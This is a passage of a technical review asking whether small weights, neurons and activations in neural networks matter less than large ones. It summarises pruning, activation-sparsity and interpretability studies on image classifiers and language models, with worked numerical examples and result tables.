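Some of the best evidence for the assumption comes from small networks trained with a penalty. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained handwritten-digit classifiers with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. They used an L1 penalty on the weights, a squared penalty or no penalty, and trained ten networks of each kind. They measured a neuron's size as the mean absolute value of its incoming and outgoing weights.

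They measured importance with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among the participants. Suppose that all hidden neurons start at zero and a researcher switches them on one by one, in some order. Neuron i's contribution in that order is the rise in accuracy when it joins:

V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)

where S is the set of neurons already on and V is the accuracy with only those neurons active. The Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders. Since n neurons have n! orders, Dixit and colleagues estimated it from a random sample. They did not retrain the networks.

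In the one-bit network described earlier, units A and B are copies and C has no effect on the output. If the task is to report x, accuracy is 50% with no units and 100% with A, B or both. A therefore raises accuracy by 50 points when it is added before B and by nothing when it is added after, so its Shapley value is 25 points. B's is the same, and C's is zero. Removing one unit at a time from the full network would give all three a score of zero.

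With an L1 penalty, weight magnitude correlated highly with the Shapley value whatever the width of the network. Without a penalty, the two were almost uncorrelated in networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task requires. The correlation rose in wider networks but stayed lower than in penalised networks.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that in a network with barely enough neurons, every neuron contributes and influence is spread over many weights, so the size of a neuron's weights is a poor guide to how much that neuron matters. Wider networks have more neurons than they need, so a few can dominate and accumulate large weights. A penalty strengthens this pattern by pushing the other weights toward zero. They offer this as one possible explanation and note that the learning rate, the starting weights and the data could also matter.

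Their ablations fit this account. In networks of 200 neurons trained with a penalty, removing the 160 neurons with the lowest Shapley values did not affect accuracy, while removing the other 40 reduced it to chance. In networks trained without a penalty, removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced accuracy only to 50%, and removing the other 160 reduced it slightly.

If a few neurons have large weights and the rest have tiny weights and contribute nothing, weight size will correlate with importance even if it doesn't rank those few correctly. The high correlation therefore supports deleting neurons that an L1 penalty has pushed close to zero, but it is weaker evidence for ranking the remaining neurons by size.

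In image networks, the smallest filters are often barely smaller than the rest. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, compared four ways of scoring filters by their norms or their distances from one another. The four rankings were almost identical in most layers, and the scores within a layer were often too close to separate redundant filters from useful ones. For example, if the norms are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.01, the last filter is the clear candidate for removal, but norms of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92 give little guidance.

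Huang and colleagues explain this with a statistical model in which the weights of trained filters are roughly normally distributed around zero, with similar variances σ² and little correlation. The norm of a filter with d weights then has a mean of about σ√d and a standard deviation of about σ/√2, so norms typically differ from the mean by a fraction 1/√(2d). For a filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in 256 channels, d is 2,304 and the typical difference is about 1.5%. Pruning the smallest filters in such a layer may be little better than pruning filters at random. The model would not apply under a penalty that pushes whole filters to zero, because the filters would no longer have similar variances.

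### Single weights in image classifiers

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights by absolute value in LeNet-5, a small early image network, and in the deeper ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and the 100-class Mini-ImageNet. By "neurons" they mean single connections, and they caution that deleting one connection is not the same as switching off a unit.

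The first of three experiments deleted one weight at a time, without retraining, and ranked the weights by how much each deletion affected test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, just over 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the most important tenth. The overlap would be 10% if size and importance were unrelated, so size predicted importance, but weakly.

Part of that weakness may come from the measurement. The test sets contained 6,000 images, so accuracy could only change in steps of about 0.017 percentage points. ResNet-18 has around 11 million weights, and deleting just one will usually not change any answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy changes are close to noise in large networks, and a noisy importance ranking would overlap little even with a perfect measure of size.

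They also argue that small weights make a growing collective contribution, partly because the overlap rises again toward the bottom of the ranking. But a collective contribution is hard to infer from deleting one weight at a time, and the higher overlap could simply mean that the smallest weights also matter least.

In the second experiment, adding the same constant to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points. The loss shrank steadily for groups of smaller weights, to 1.3 points for the smallest tenth. Changing a random tenth cut accuracy by 6.3 points. These results support the assumption that smaller weights matter less. On Mini-ImageNet, however, subtracting a constant from some groups of small weights did more damage than subtracting it from the largest weights. Such exceptions depended on the dataset and the type of change, and Chen and colleagues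 do not treat them as an established effect.

In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The networks regained their accuracy, and sometimes exceeded it, after losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. After losing that tenth, the two ResNets stayed near chance on CIFAR-10, according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives a loss of only 10 to 20%. The researchers then divided the largest tenth further and traced the permanent damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The ResNets recovered almost fully from the loss of other large weights.

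Batch normalisation might explain the narrow band. ResNet-50 has about 27,000 channel scales γ, roughly 0.1% of its parameters. They normally start at 1, far above most convolution weights. If the ranking included them, deleting the top 0.1% would have made the output of most channels constant, and retraining the other weights could not have reversed that. LeNet-5, which has no batch normalisation, kept its accuracy above chance after losing the largest tenth of its weights. However, Chen and colleagues describe the ranked weights as filter weights, so this explanation is only a conjecture. They suggest that lost capacity may account for part of the damage, and they report no estimates of variation between runs.

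The experiments are therefore evidence that a weight's size does not closely match its importance. They do not show that small weights are indispensable, because the networks could relearn what any of the smaller tenths of the weights had contributed.

### Pooling layers can reverse the result

Chen and colleagues ranked the weights of all layers together, and an older study shows how much that choice can matter. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by decodable information instead of size. They recorded only whether each ReLU neuron was active or zero on an image, and calculated the mutual information between that bit and the image's class. They then set more and more neurons to zero, starting from either end of the ranking, and measured accuracy without retraining. Most of their results are averages over 50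 networks.

In one study, researchers ranked the neurons in both hidden layers of a digit classifier together by how much information each carried about the class. Removing the least informative neurons first did more harm than removing neurons at random, slightly more in networks trained with weight decay and much more in those trained with dropout. The least informative neurons thus appeared to be the important ones. But when the researchers ranked each layer separately, removing the least informative neurons first generally did less harm than random removal.

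The reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. First-layer neurons respond to general features, so each carries little information about the class. Second-layer neurons combine those features, so each carries more, but many are redundant. In the networks trained with dropout, most first-layer neurons scored lower than any neuron in the second layer. Pruning by a combined ranking therefore removed almost the entire first layer before removing any of the second, which cannot work without the first.

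Amjad and colleagues conclude that researchers should not compare these scores across layers. They suspect the same applies to weight magnitude, which may also be distributed differently in each layer. In Chen and colleagues' ranking, the largest weights may come mostly from a few layers, and the network may be sensitive to damage in those layers for reasons other than the weights' size.

Even within a layer, the amount of information that could be decoded from a neuron only partly predicted whether the neuron was necessary. In one layer of 500 neurons, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, the 100 most informative were enough for full accuracy. But the network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 of the most informative were removed, because the remaining neurons could compensate. The relation between information and necessity was also weaker in networks with batch normalisation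 and in those that used sigmoid activations instead of ReLU.

### Hard tasks in language models

Unlike the networks discussed so far, which had a single task, a pretrained language model has many, and weights that one task doesn't need may be necessary for another. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) proposed that small weights in such models contain knowledge needed mainly for difficult tasks. The name refers to stretches of the genome that biologists once thought had no function.

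Researchers deleted the smallest individual weights in a single step from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and from Vicuna, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa after pruning but tested Vicuna without retraining it. To vary difficulty within a task, they changed the amount of training data, the number of answer options, the length of the text containing the answer or the number of worked examples in the prompt. They also compared different tasks, using the gap between human and model accuracy to measure difficulty.

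Deleting 10 to 15% of the weights made little difference on the easier versions of the task. When the prompt included five worked examples, Vicuna could lose up to 14% of its weights without a drop in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but its accuracy did drop when the prompt included none. Performance fell further as Yin and colleagues deleted more weights, and it fell faster on harder versions of the task. Two more elaborate pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, produced the same pattern.

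Some of this pattern may come from the scoring. Yin and colleagues express each loss as a share of the intact model's accuracy. Guessing gives 50% with two answer options and 25% with four. If an intact model scores 60% with two options and 50% with four, a pruned model that can only guess loses about 17% of that accuracy in the first case and 50% in the second. The harder, four-option version would show the larger loss even if pruning had destroyed the same knowledge in both. This objection does not apply to tasks in which the model must write out its answer. A weakened model might also fail hard tasks first, whichever weights it had lost. As a check, Yin and colleagues stored all the weights at lower precision instead of deleting the small ones, and found no such regular relation between loss and difficulty.

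The fine-tuning experiments provide better evidence about the small weights themselves. Yin and colleagues either froze RoBERTa's small weights at their pretrained values or set them to zero and let them change during fine-tuning. Freezing 90% of the weights did no visible harm on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and freezing 70% did none on harder tasks. Resetting the small weights to zero gave clearly worse results, even though they could then be trained. Performance therefore depended more on their pretrained values than on the ability to adjust them.

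However, removing the smallest 70 or 90% of a model's weights removes most of the model, including weights that are not near zero. Yin and colleagues call the loss irreversible, but they tested only fine-tuning on the target task, which uses far less data than pretraining. More extensive retraining might have recovered more.

Other work on language models confirms that a single average can miss the damage. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), pruned models in tests with the LLM-KICK benchmark did much worse on questions requiring factual knowledge once 25 to 30% of their weights were gone. Yet their perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, hardly changed. Models pruned by deleting a fixed number of weights from every small block lost over 97% of their accuracy on one set of factual questions. The paper also mentions evidence that pruning can improve a model's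 ability to follow instructions.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed whole neurons from the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's own task than on general questions and conversation:

(mean |activation| on the task − mean |activation| on other text) / standard deviation

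A neuron with small activations can still score highly because of the division. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring neurons from every layer, then tried to restore performance by fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Intact | 10% removed | 20% removed | 35% removed | 35% removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 94.5 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
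| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 82.1 | 68.9 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Programming, 7 billion | 85.4 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Programming, 1.5 billion | 62.8 | 45.1 | 32.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues place the limit of safe pruning at 15 to 20%, but the smaller programming model lost 15 points when only about 5% of its neurons were removed. Removing neurons at random did more damage than removing the lowest-scoring ones, and removing roughly the highest-scoring 10% made performance collapse. The score therefore helped to find dispensable neurons, but the models needed much of what even the lowest-scoring third contained, and fine-tuning only partly replaced it.

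Removing neurons also damaged the models' writing in ways that accuracy did not measure. With 30% of its neurons gone, the larger mathematics model still solved 69% of the problems, but 99.7% of its responses ended in repetition or never stopped properly. Siam and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the model gave the correct answer before this happened. Fine-tuning reduced these failures to 23%.

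### Rare and ambiguous inputs

A pruned network can also lose its ability to recognise a few kinds of input while its average accuracy barely changes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of test images, so a network that stopped recognising one class entirely would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such losses in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training so that the remaining weights had time to adapt.

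They then tested whether each class had gained or lost more accuracy than the average. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 intact networks. The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected differently from the average | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
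| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The first row of pruned networks is weak evidence. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold for each class, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would cross it by chance. Rounding the weights to 16 bits, which left accuracy almost unchanged, affected 58 classes and 2,019 images. At 50% pruning and above, the number of affected classes is too large to be due to chance. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

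Even intact networks classified only 40% of the affected images correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Several objects appeared in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others, so part of what the pruned networks lost was the ability to reproduce questionable labels.

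In a dataset of celebrity photographs, the images affected by pruning more often had attributes that were rare in the data. Hooker and colleagues suggest that a large network uses most of its capacity for unusual examples like these. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to damaged images. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy by about 5% of its original value on clean ImageNet images and by 40% on images with one kind of artificial noise.

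The damage depends on how much spare capacity the network has. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, 90% pruning significantly affected two of them. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that vision networks can lose 90 to 95% of their weights without a significant increase in measures of bias, including consistent errors and unequal treatment of protected groups. This is compatible with Hooker and colleagues' results, because a network can change its predictions on many individual images without treating any protected group worse overall.

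### Many small effects at once

Accuracy also doesn't capture effects that are too small to change an answer on their own. Suppose a network's top answer leads the runner-up by a score of 1, and deleting any one of 10,000 small weights shifts that lead by 0.001. If the shifts are in random directions, deleting all 10,000 weights moves the lead by about 0.1, because random shifts add up in proportion to the square root of their number. If every shift reduces the lead, it falls by 10 and the answer changes. The individual effects are the same size in both cases, so only deleting the weights together can distinguish them.

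Dixit and colleagues found a collective effect of this sort in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts (alternative feed-forward blocks) in each layer. They ranked its 256 experts by contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on school mathematics problems without retraining it. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the lowest five reduced it by an average of 4%.

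Neurons can also carry decodable information jointly. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two binary neurons that are each independent of the class but together determine it, because the class is 1 exactly when they differ. Each neuron has zero mutual information with the class, so pruning the neurons that score lowest on that measure would delete both first.

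## Small activations in transformer feed-forward layers

Pruning removes a weight or a neuron for every input, but the neurons with small activations in a language model's feed-forward layers differ from token to token. A neuron's activation can be near zero on one token and among the largest in its layer on the next. A model might therefore be able to work without its small activations on each token, even if none of its neurons could be removed permanently.

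### Exact zeros and near-zeros

A neuron's pre-activation, u, is the weighted sum of its inputs before the nonlinearity. Squared ReLU, max(0, u)², turns negative pre-activations into zeros, as ReLU does. It also shrinks values between 0 and 1, so 0.1 becomes 0.01. A neuron whose activation is exactly zero adds nothing to the layer's output, so skipping it doesn't change that output. The zero can still carry decodable information, because it means the pre-activation was not positive.

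Most recent language models use smooth functions instead, usually GELU or SiLU (another name for Swish). Both multiply the pre-activation by a number between 0 and 1:

GELU(u) = u · Φ(u), SiLU(u) = u · sigmoid(u)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 at u = −0.75, and SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at u = −1.28. Below those points, both functions climb back toward zero.

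| Pre-activation | ReLU | Squared ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.03 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

SiLU gives different outputs for pre-activations of −1 and −5, whereas ReLU gives zero for both. Smooth functions such as SiLU can therefore preserve distinctions that ReLU erases. They still blur some distinctions, since SiLU gives about −0.14 for both −3 and −0.34.

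In a gated layer, these functions produce only the gate value, which the layer multiplies by a separate "up" value, so a neuron with a small gate can still make a large contribution. A gate of −0.2 with an up value of 30 gives −6, while a gate of 2 with an up value of 0.5 gives 1, so ranking these two neurons by gate magnitude would put the larger contribution last. A gate that equals −0.2 on every input carries no information itself, but it still passes on a fifth of the up value with its sign reversed, and zeroing it would remove whatever information the up value carries from the neuron's output.

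### How much a model can ignore

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many small activations a model can lose without retraining. For each token and layer, they kept the largest activations whose absolute values added up to a fraction p of the total and set the rest to zero. If the absolute values are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and p is 0.9, the rule keeps the largest three and zeroes the other two, or 40% of the vector.

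They used the same p in every layer and lowered it until the model's average accuracy on nine standard tests, mostly of reasoning and general knowledge, fell below 99% of its original level. The highest share of zeros before that point is the model's critical sparsity. They measured it separately for the gates, the up values and the products of the two, which are the neurons' activations. The table gives results for some of their pretrained models.

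| Model | Products zeroed | Gates zeroed | Up values zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 23% | 33% |
| Gemma3, 12 billion | 69% | 42% | 42% |
| Gemma3, 27 billion | 74% | 53% | 42% |
| Llama3.2, 1 billion | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Llama3.1, 8 billion | 52% | 28% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 47% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 71% | 40% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 66% | 40% | 52% |

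Every model tolerated more zeros among the products than among the gates. This would happen if some small gates multiply large up values, because zeroing by gate size then removes some large products. The size of the product is a better guide than that of either factor to which values can be zeroed with little effect on the model.

Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, although the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tolerated more than the 32-billion one. Tolerance also depended on training. The instruction-tuned version of the largest Gemma model could lose 84% of its products, compared with 74% for the pretrained version.

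Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that larger models have a growing tail of neurons that contribute little to performance. These neurons differ from token to token, so the result does not identify neurons that one could delete. The result also varies by task, which an average over nine tests can hide. For LLaDA-8B, which fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word at a time, critical sparsity ranged from 51% on a test of resolving pronouns to 83% on a test of physical common sense.

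Accuracy can also fail to reflect changes in how a model writes. In a small Qwen model trained to reason at length before answering, zeroing more values tended to make the responses longer. Some exceeded the length limit, which lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

The study did not measure the loss from zeroing one layer at a time, so it provides less evidence about individual layers. In LLaDA-8B, a fixed p zeroed the largest share of values in the earliest and latest layers and a somewhat smaller share in the middle. Activity is therefore concentrated in fewer neurons in the earliest and latest layers, but this does not show that small values matter less there.

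### What a constant can repair

Zeroing small values can do damage by removing the differences between inputs that those values carried and by shifting the average input to the next calculation. Suppose a neuron takes the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on three tokens. Replacing all three with zero causes a mean squared error of about 0.097, while replacing them with 0.3 causes an error of only about 0.007, even though a constant carries no information about which token the model is reading.

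Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, tested how much of the damage a constant can repair in real models. They zeroed the small inputs to the linear maps in both attention and feed-forward layers, then added a learned vector α that is the same for every input:

W·S(x) + W·α

S(x) keeps the entries of x whose absolute value exceeds a threshold and sets the others to zero. Xu and colleagues call this addition "spontaneous neurons", after brain cells that fire without a stimulus. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the α vectors to match the intact model's next-word probabilities as closely as possible. Since W·α is constant after training, the finished model can store it as a bias with almost no overhead.

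For the final layer, they derive an approximate condition that the best α must satisfy. If r(x) = x − S(x) is the vector of suppressed values, the condition is

E[Wᵀ H W (α − r(x))] = 0

where E is the average over inputs and H measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each change. If H were the same for every input, the average of the suppressed values, α = E[r(x)], would satisfy the condition. H does vary, so the solution is closer to a weighted average that counts an input more when the output is more sensitive.

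The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Model | Intact | 50% zeroed | 50% zeroed, with constant | 60% zeroed | 60% zeroed, with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 | 11.62 | 9.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.99 | 9.75 | 9.26 | 11.38 | 10.42 |

The constants removed between 27% and 64% of the increase in perplexity. Some of that improvement probably comes from adaptation to Wikipedia text, which Xu and colleagues also used to train the constants. With 25% of values zeroed, Qwen3-8B with constants had slightly lower perplexity than the intact model, 8.94 against 8.99. When the constants were trained on general web text instead, they removed 25% of the increase for Llama at 50% sparsity and 12% for Mistral.

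Part of the harm from suppressing small values therefore comes from a shift in averages, and that part is not evidence that the values carried information about the input. In most of the tests, however, the constants removed less than half of the harm. Llama3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.1% to 59.7% with half the values zeroed, and the constants raised it only to 61.0%. The remaining harm most likely occurs because the model uses the way small values vary from one input to another.

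Another experiment suggests that better training might repair more of the damage. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, learning a bias vector directly left perplexity at 17.07, about the same as with no repair, while learning α lowered it to 15.43. Every W·α is itself a bias vector, so a direct bias could make the same correction. The difference must therefore come from how well each was trained, although Xu and colleagues describe the direct bias as less expressive. The damage that remains after the repair is thus an upper estimate of the damage a constant cannot fix.

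Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to a lack of units that are active on every token. They show that the share of such units falls exponentially as the text gets longer. Chance alone would produce a similar decline. If every unit fell below the threshold on a random 10% of tokens, only about 0.003% of units would stay above it for 100 tokens in a row. The finding is stronger evidence that few units are always large than that the lack of such units causes the damage.

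The constants helped most at the input to W_down, where they replace the feed-forward neurons' activations, and helped more in the lower layers. The suppressed values there seem to have had the largest average effect.

### Pretraining with an L1 penalty

The models in these experiments learned without any pressure to keep their activations sparse. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained language models from scratch with an L1 penalty, so that the models could adapt to having few active neurons. They used gated layers with ReLU on the gate, and added to the training loss

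λ · (average of |h| over all layers, tokens and neurons)

where h is the product of gate and up value. Rescaling the up weights could lower this penalty without changing the output, but it cannot turn a positive gate into an exact zero. The number of non-zero neurons is therefore a sounder measure of sparsity here than the average size of their activations.

Models with 1.5 billion parameters had 5,632 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Without a penalty, an average of 911 neurons (16%) were active per token. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the value that Cetin and colleagues recommend, the average was 29, or about 0.5%. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the strongest of the eight settings they tried, the average was less than one.

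The recommended penalty lowered the mean score on seven tests of reasoning and common sense from 46.4% to 46.2%. Results were similar at other sizes:

| Parameters | Mean score without penalty | Mean score with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% |

The larger models also activated fewer neurons, an average of 24 in the 2-billion-parameter model compared with 39 in the smallest. Skipping the zeros let the models process text 17 to 21% faster.

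These averages are not very sensitive to lost knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, every model scored between 18.6% and 22.3%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The smallest model lost 3.6 points on easy science questions but gained on other tests. The training loss is more informative. It rose from 2.255 to 2.297, or about 4% higher perplexity, so the penalty did make the model slightly worse. Cetin and colleagues report essentially no drop in scores up to λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵, but their detailed results show a fall from 46.4% to 44.8% at that setting.

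At the recommended setting, over 30% of the neurons were dead, meaning that they stayed at zero throughout a training step of about a million tokens. Most died within roughly the first billion tokens of training. A neuron whose gate is always zero cannot easily recover, because its gate and up weights get no gradient from the error. It may therefore be dead because of chance events early in training rather than because it had nothing useful to compute.

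Cetin and colleagues tried to revive dead neurons by mixing a little random noise into their gate weights after every training step. Almost no dead neurons remained, and an average of 29 neurons still fired on each token. The mean score rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, but the training loss did not improve, so there is little sign that the revived neurons added much.

The number of units that end up silent depends on when the penalty starts as well as on its strength. Cetin and colleagues trained without a penalty for 5,000 steps, then gradually raised λ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the recommended value. An average of 108 neurons still stayed active, and hardly any died.

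A neuron that is inactive on most text may still be useful on some of it. In the recommended 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tokens with the fewest active neurons were often fragments of web addresses or words like "doesn", where the next token is easy to predict. Tokens with the most active neurons included "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". The token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the average number.

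Exact zeros can also carry information collectively. If a neuron fires on 0.5% of tokens, knowing whether it fired gives at most 0.05 bits on average, but the pattern across 5,632 such neurons could carry up to about 260 bits. The real figure must be lower because neurons tend to fire together.

Networks can also be made selective without an L1 penalty. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes models that learned to switch off some of their own units during training. This made their circuits, the sets of units behind particular behaviours, more localised, but it also lowered the models' overall sparsity, meaning that fewer units were silent. Cetin and colleagues report how many neurons fire and on which tokens, but not whether their L1 penalty made the model's circuits more localised.

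### Small negative values and grammar

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested the near-zero outputs of smooth activation functions by removing only the negative values of selected neurons. They chose neurons by the shape of their pre-activation distributions rather than their size. For each neuron, they collected pre-activations over a large sample of Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean zero and variance one, and measured their Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution. For single numbers, this distance is the average gap between two sets of values after sorting each set. It is close to zero for a neuron whose values form a bell curve and high for one whose values form several clusters.

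High-scoring neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues confirmed this by comparing pairs of inputs and dividing the difference in output by the difference in input. When they chose neurons by this ratio instead of by score, they got mostly the same neurons and the same overall result.

They then took the top 1% of neurons in each layer and replaced each pre-activation a of the gate with

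max(a, 0)

just before SiLU. Positive values stayed the same and negative ones became zero. In Llama-3.1-8B this affected about 143 neurons in each layer. Since SiLU never goes below −0.28, no gate changed directly by more than that amount.

Clamping the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances raised perplexity far more than clamping randomly chosen neurons. Clamping the top 2% doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and clamping the top 5% doubled it in Qwen. To check whether the damage was specific to grammar, Kong and colleagues made a second version of each model with about the same perplexity as the version with the top 1% clamped. In this version they clamped the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, which took 40% of each layer in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

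Two of the tests, BLiMP and TSE, consist of pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a broad range of grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs and concentrates on dependencies between distant words, such as a verb and its subject. Eight other tests cover science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

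| Model | Neurons clamped | BLiMP | TSE | Mean of the eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 81.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| | Top 1% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 69.9% |
| | Bottom 40% | 81.5% | 85.9% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 83.3% | 84.6% | 73.2% |
| | Top 1% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 72.3% |
| | Bottom 50% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82.5% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| | Top 1% | 80.6% | 78.6% | 72.9% |
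| | Bottom 20% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 73.2% |

Clamping a random 1% changed the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points. In Llama and Mistral, clamping the top 1% brought TSE close to chance, while clamping the far larger group of low-scoring neurons left grammar largely intact but did more damage on the other tests. In Qwen, which doesn't show this split, clamping the top 1% did slightly more harm than the control on both kinds of test, with the greatest difference on TSE.

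In the control, removing the negative values of the bottom 40% of neurons in Llama cut its accuracy on easy science questions from 81.1% to 60.4%. So the small negative values of neurons with ordinary distributions are also useful, at least in large numbers.

In Llama, clamping the top 1% made determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs harder to predict than the control did, but not nouns, verbs or adjectives. Grammar was most sensitive to clamping in the early layers. Clamping only the first four layers raised the error on words such as "ever", which need a negative context, by about 20 points.

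Kong and colleagues also examined single neurons in Pythia-1.4B, an older model with GELU and no gates. One neuron separated words like "for" and "the", although their input vectors were similar. In eight of the ten pairs that it separated most, both pre-activations were negative, one much further below zero than the other. GELU maps the more negative value almost to zero but leaves the other negative, so the difference reaches the next layer. ReLU would have set both values to zero and erased the difference. In Llama, most of the widely separated pairs had one positive and one negative value, so this mechanism is less common there.

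In another control, Kong and colleagues tested the importance of the sign by making the negative outputs of SiLU positive instead of zeroing them, so that −0.2 became 0.2. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, about as bad as guessing uniformly among 2,277 tokens. The size of every gate stayed the same, so a ranking by activation magnitude would not have changed.

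Flipping a value changes it by twice as much as zeroing it does, so flipping should do more damage. If the loss grew with the square of the change, flipping would add four times as much loss as zeroing. It added more than eight times as much loss as a doubling of perplexity would. Such a large change may also push later layers into states that never occurred in training. Kong and colleagues measured only perplexity in this test, so the result does not show whether the sign matters especially for grammar.

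Zeroing the positive side of the same neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative side, and Kong and colleagues conclude that positive values carry most of the information. Size is therefore a reasonable guide to which side matters more, but it would be a mistake to treat the negative side as empty.

The experiments show that the models use what passes through the negative side of these gates, but they don't show exactly where the information is. A gate that stays near −0.2 passes on the up value even if the gate's own value barely changes from word to word, and clamping the gate removes both the up value and any information in the gate's variation. None of the controls replaced the negative values with their average, which would have kept the up value and removed only the variation in the gate. The Pythia neuron has no up value, so it is better evidence that differences among negative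 values can themselves carry information.

### Different concepts at different levels

Researchers often describe a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most. This works if the neuron represents one concept and its activation shows how strongly that concept is present. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts can occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation, so the inputs that activate it most show only part of what it does.

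Suppose a neuron takes values between 4 and 6 on text about sport, between 1 and 2 on text about law, and close to zero on everything else. The text that activates it most would all be about sport, so a researcher would label it a sport neuron. Someone who knew these ranges could also use it to recognise legal text. If every value below 3 were set to zero, the label would still be accurate, but the neuron would no longer distinguish law from other non-sport topics.

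Separate bands are evidence of decodable information, but the network may not use it. If a later layer only multiplies the neuron's activation by one weight, legal text would have the same effect as sport, only weaker. A response specific to law would require another nonlinearity or input from other neurons. The Pythia neuron that Kong and colleagues studied has a similar structure below zero, where "for" and "the" take different negative values. Examining only its highest activations would not have revealed that distinction.

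## Shrunken activations in sparse autoencoders

A neuron that takes one range of values on inputs about sport and another on inputs about law is hard to describe, so researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope of getting units that each respond to one thing. But the classic training method uses an L1 penalty, which makes the activations of those units systematically too small.

### Where the shrinkage enters

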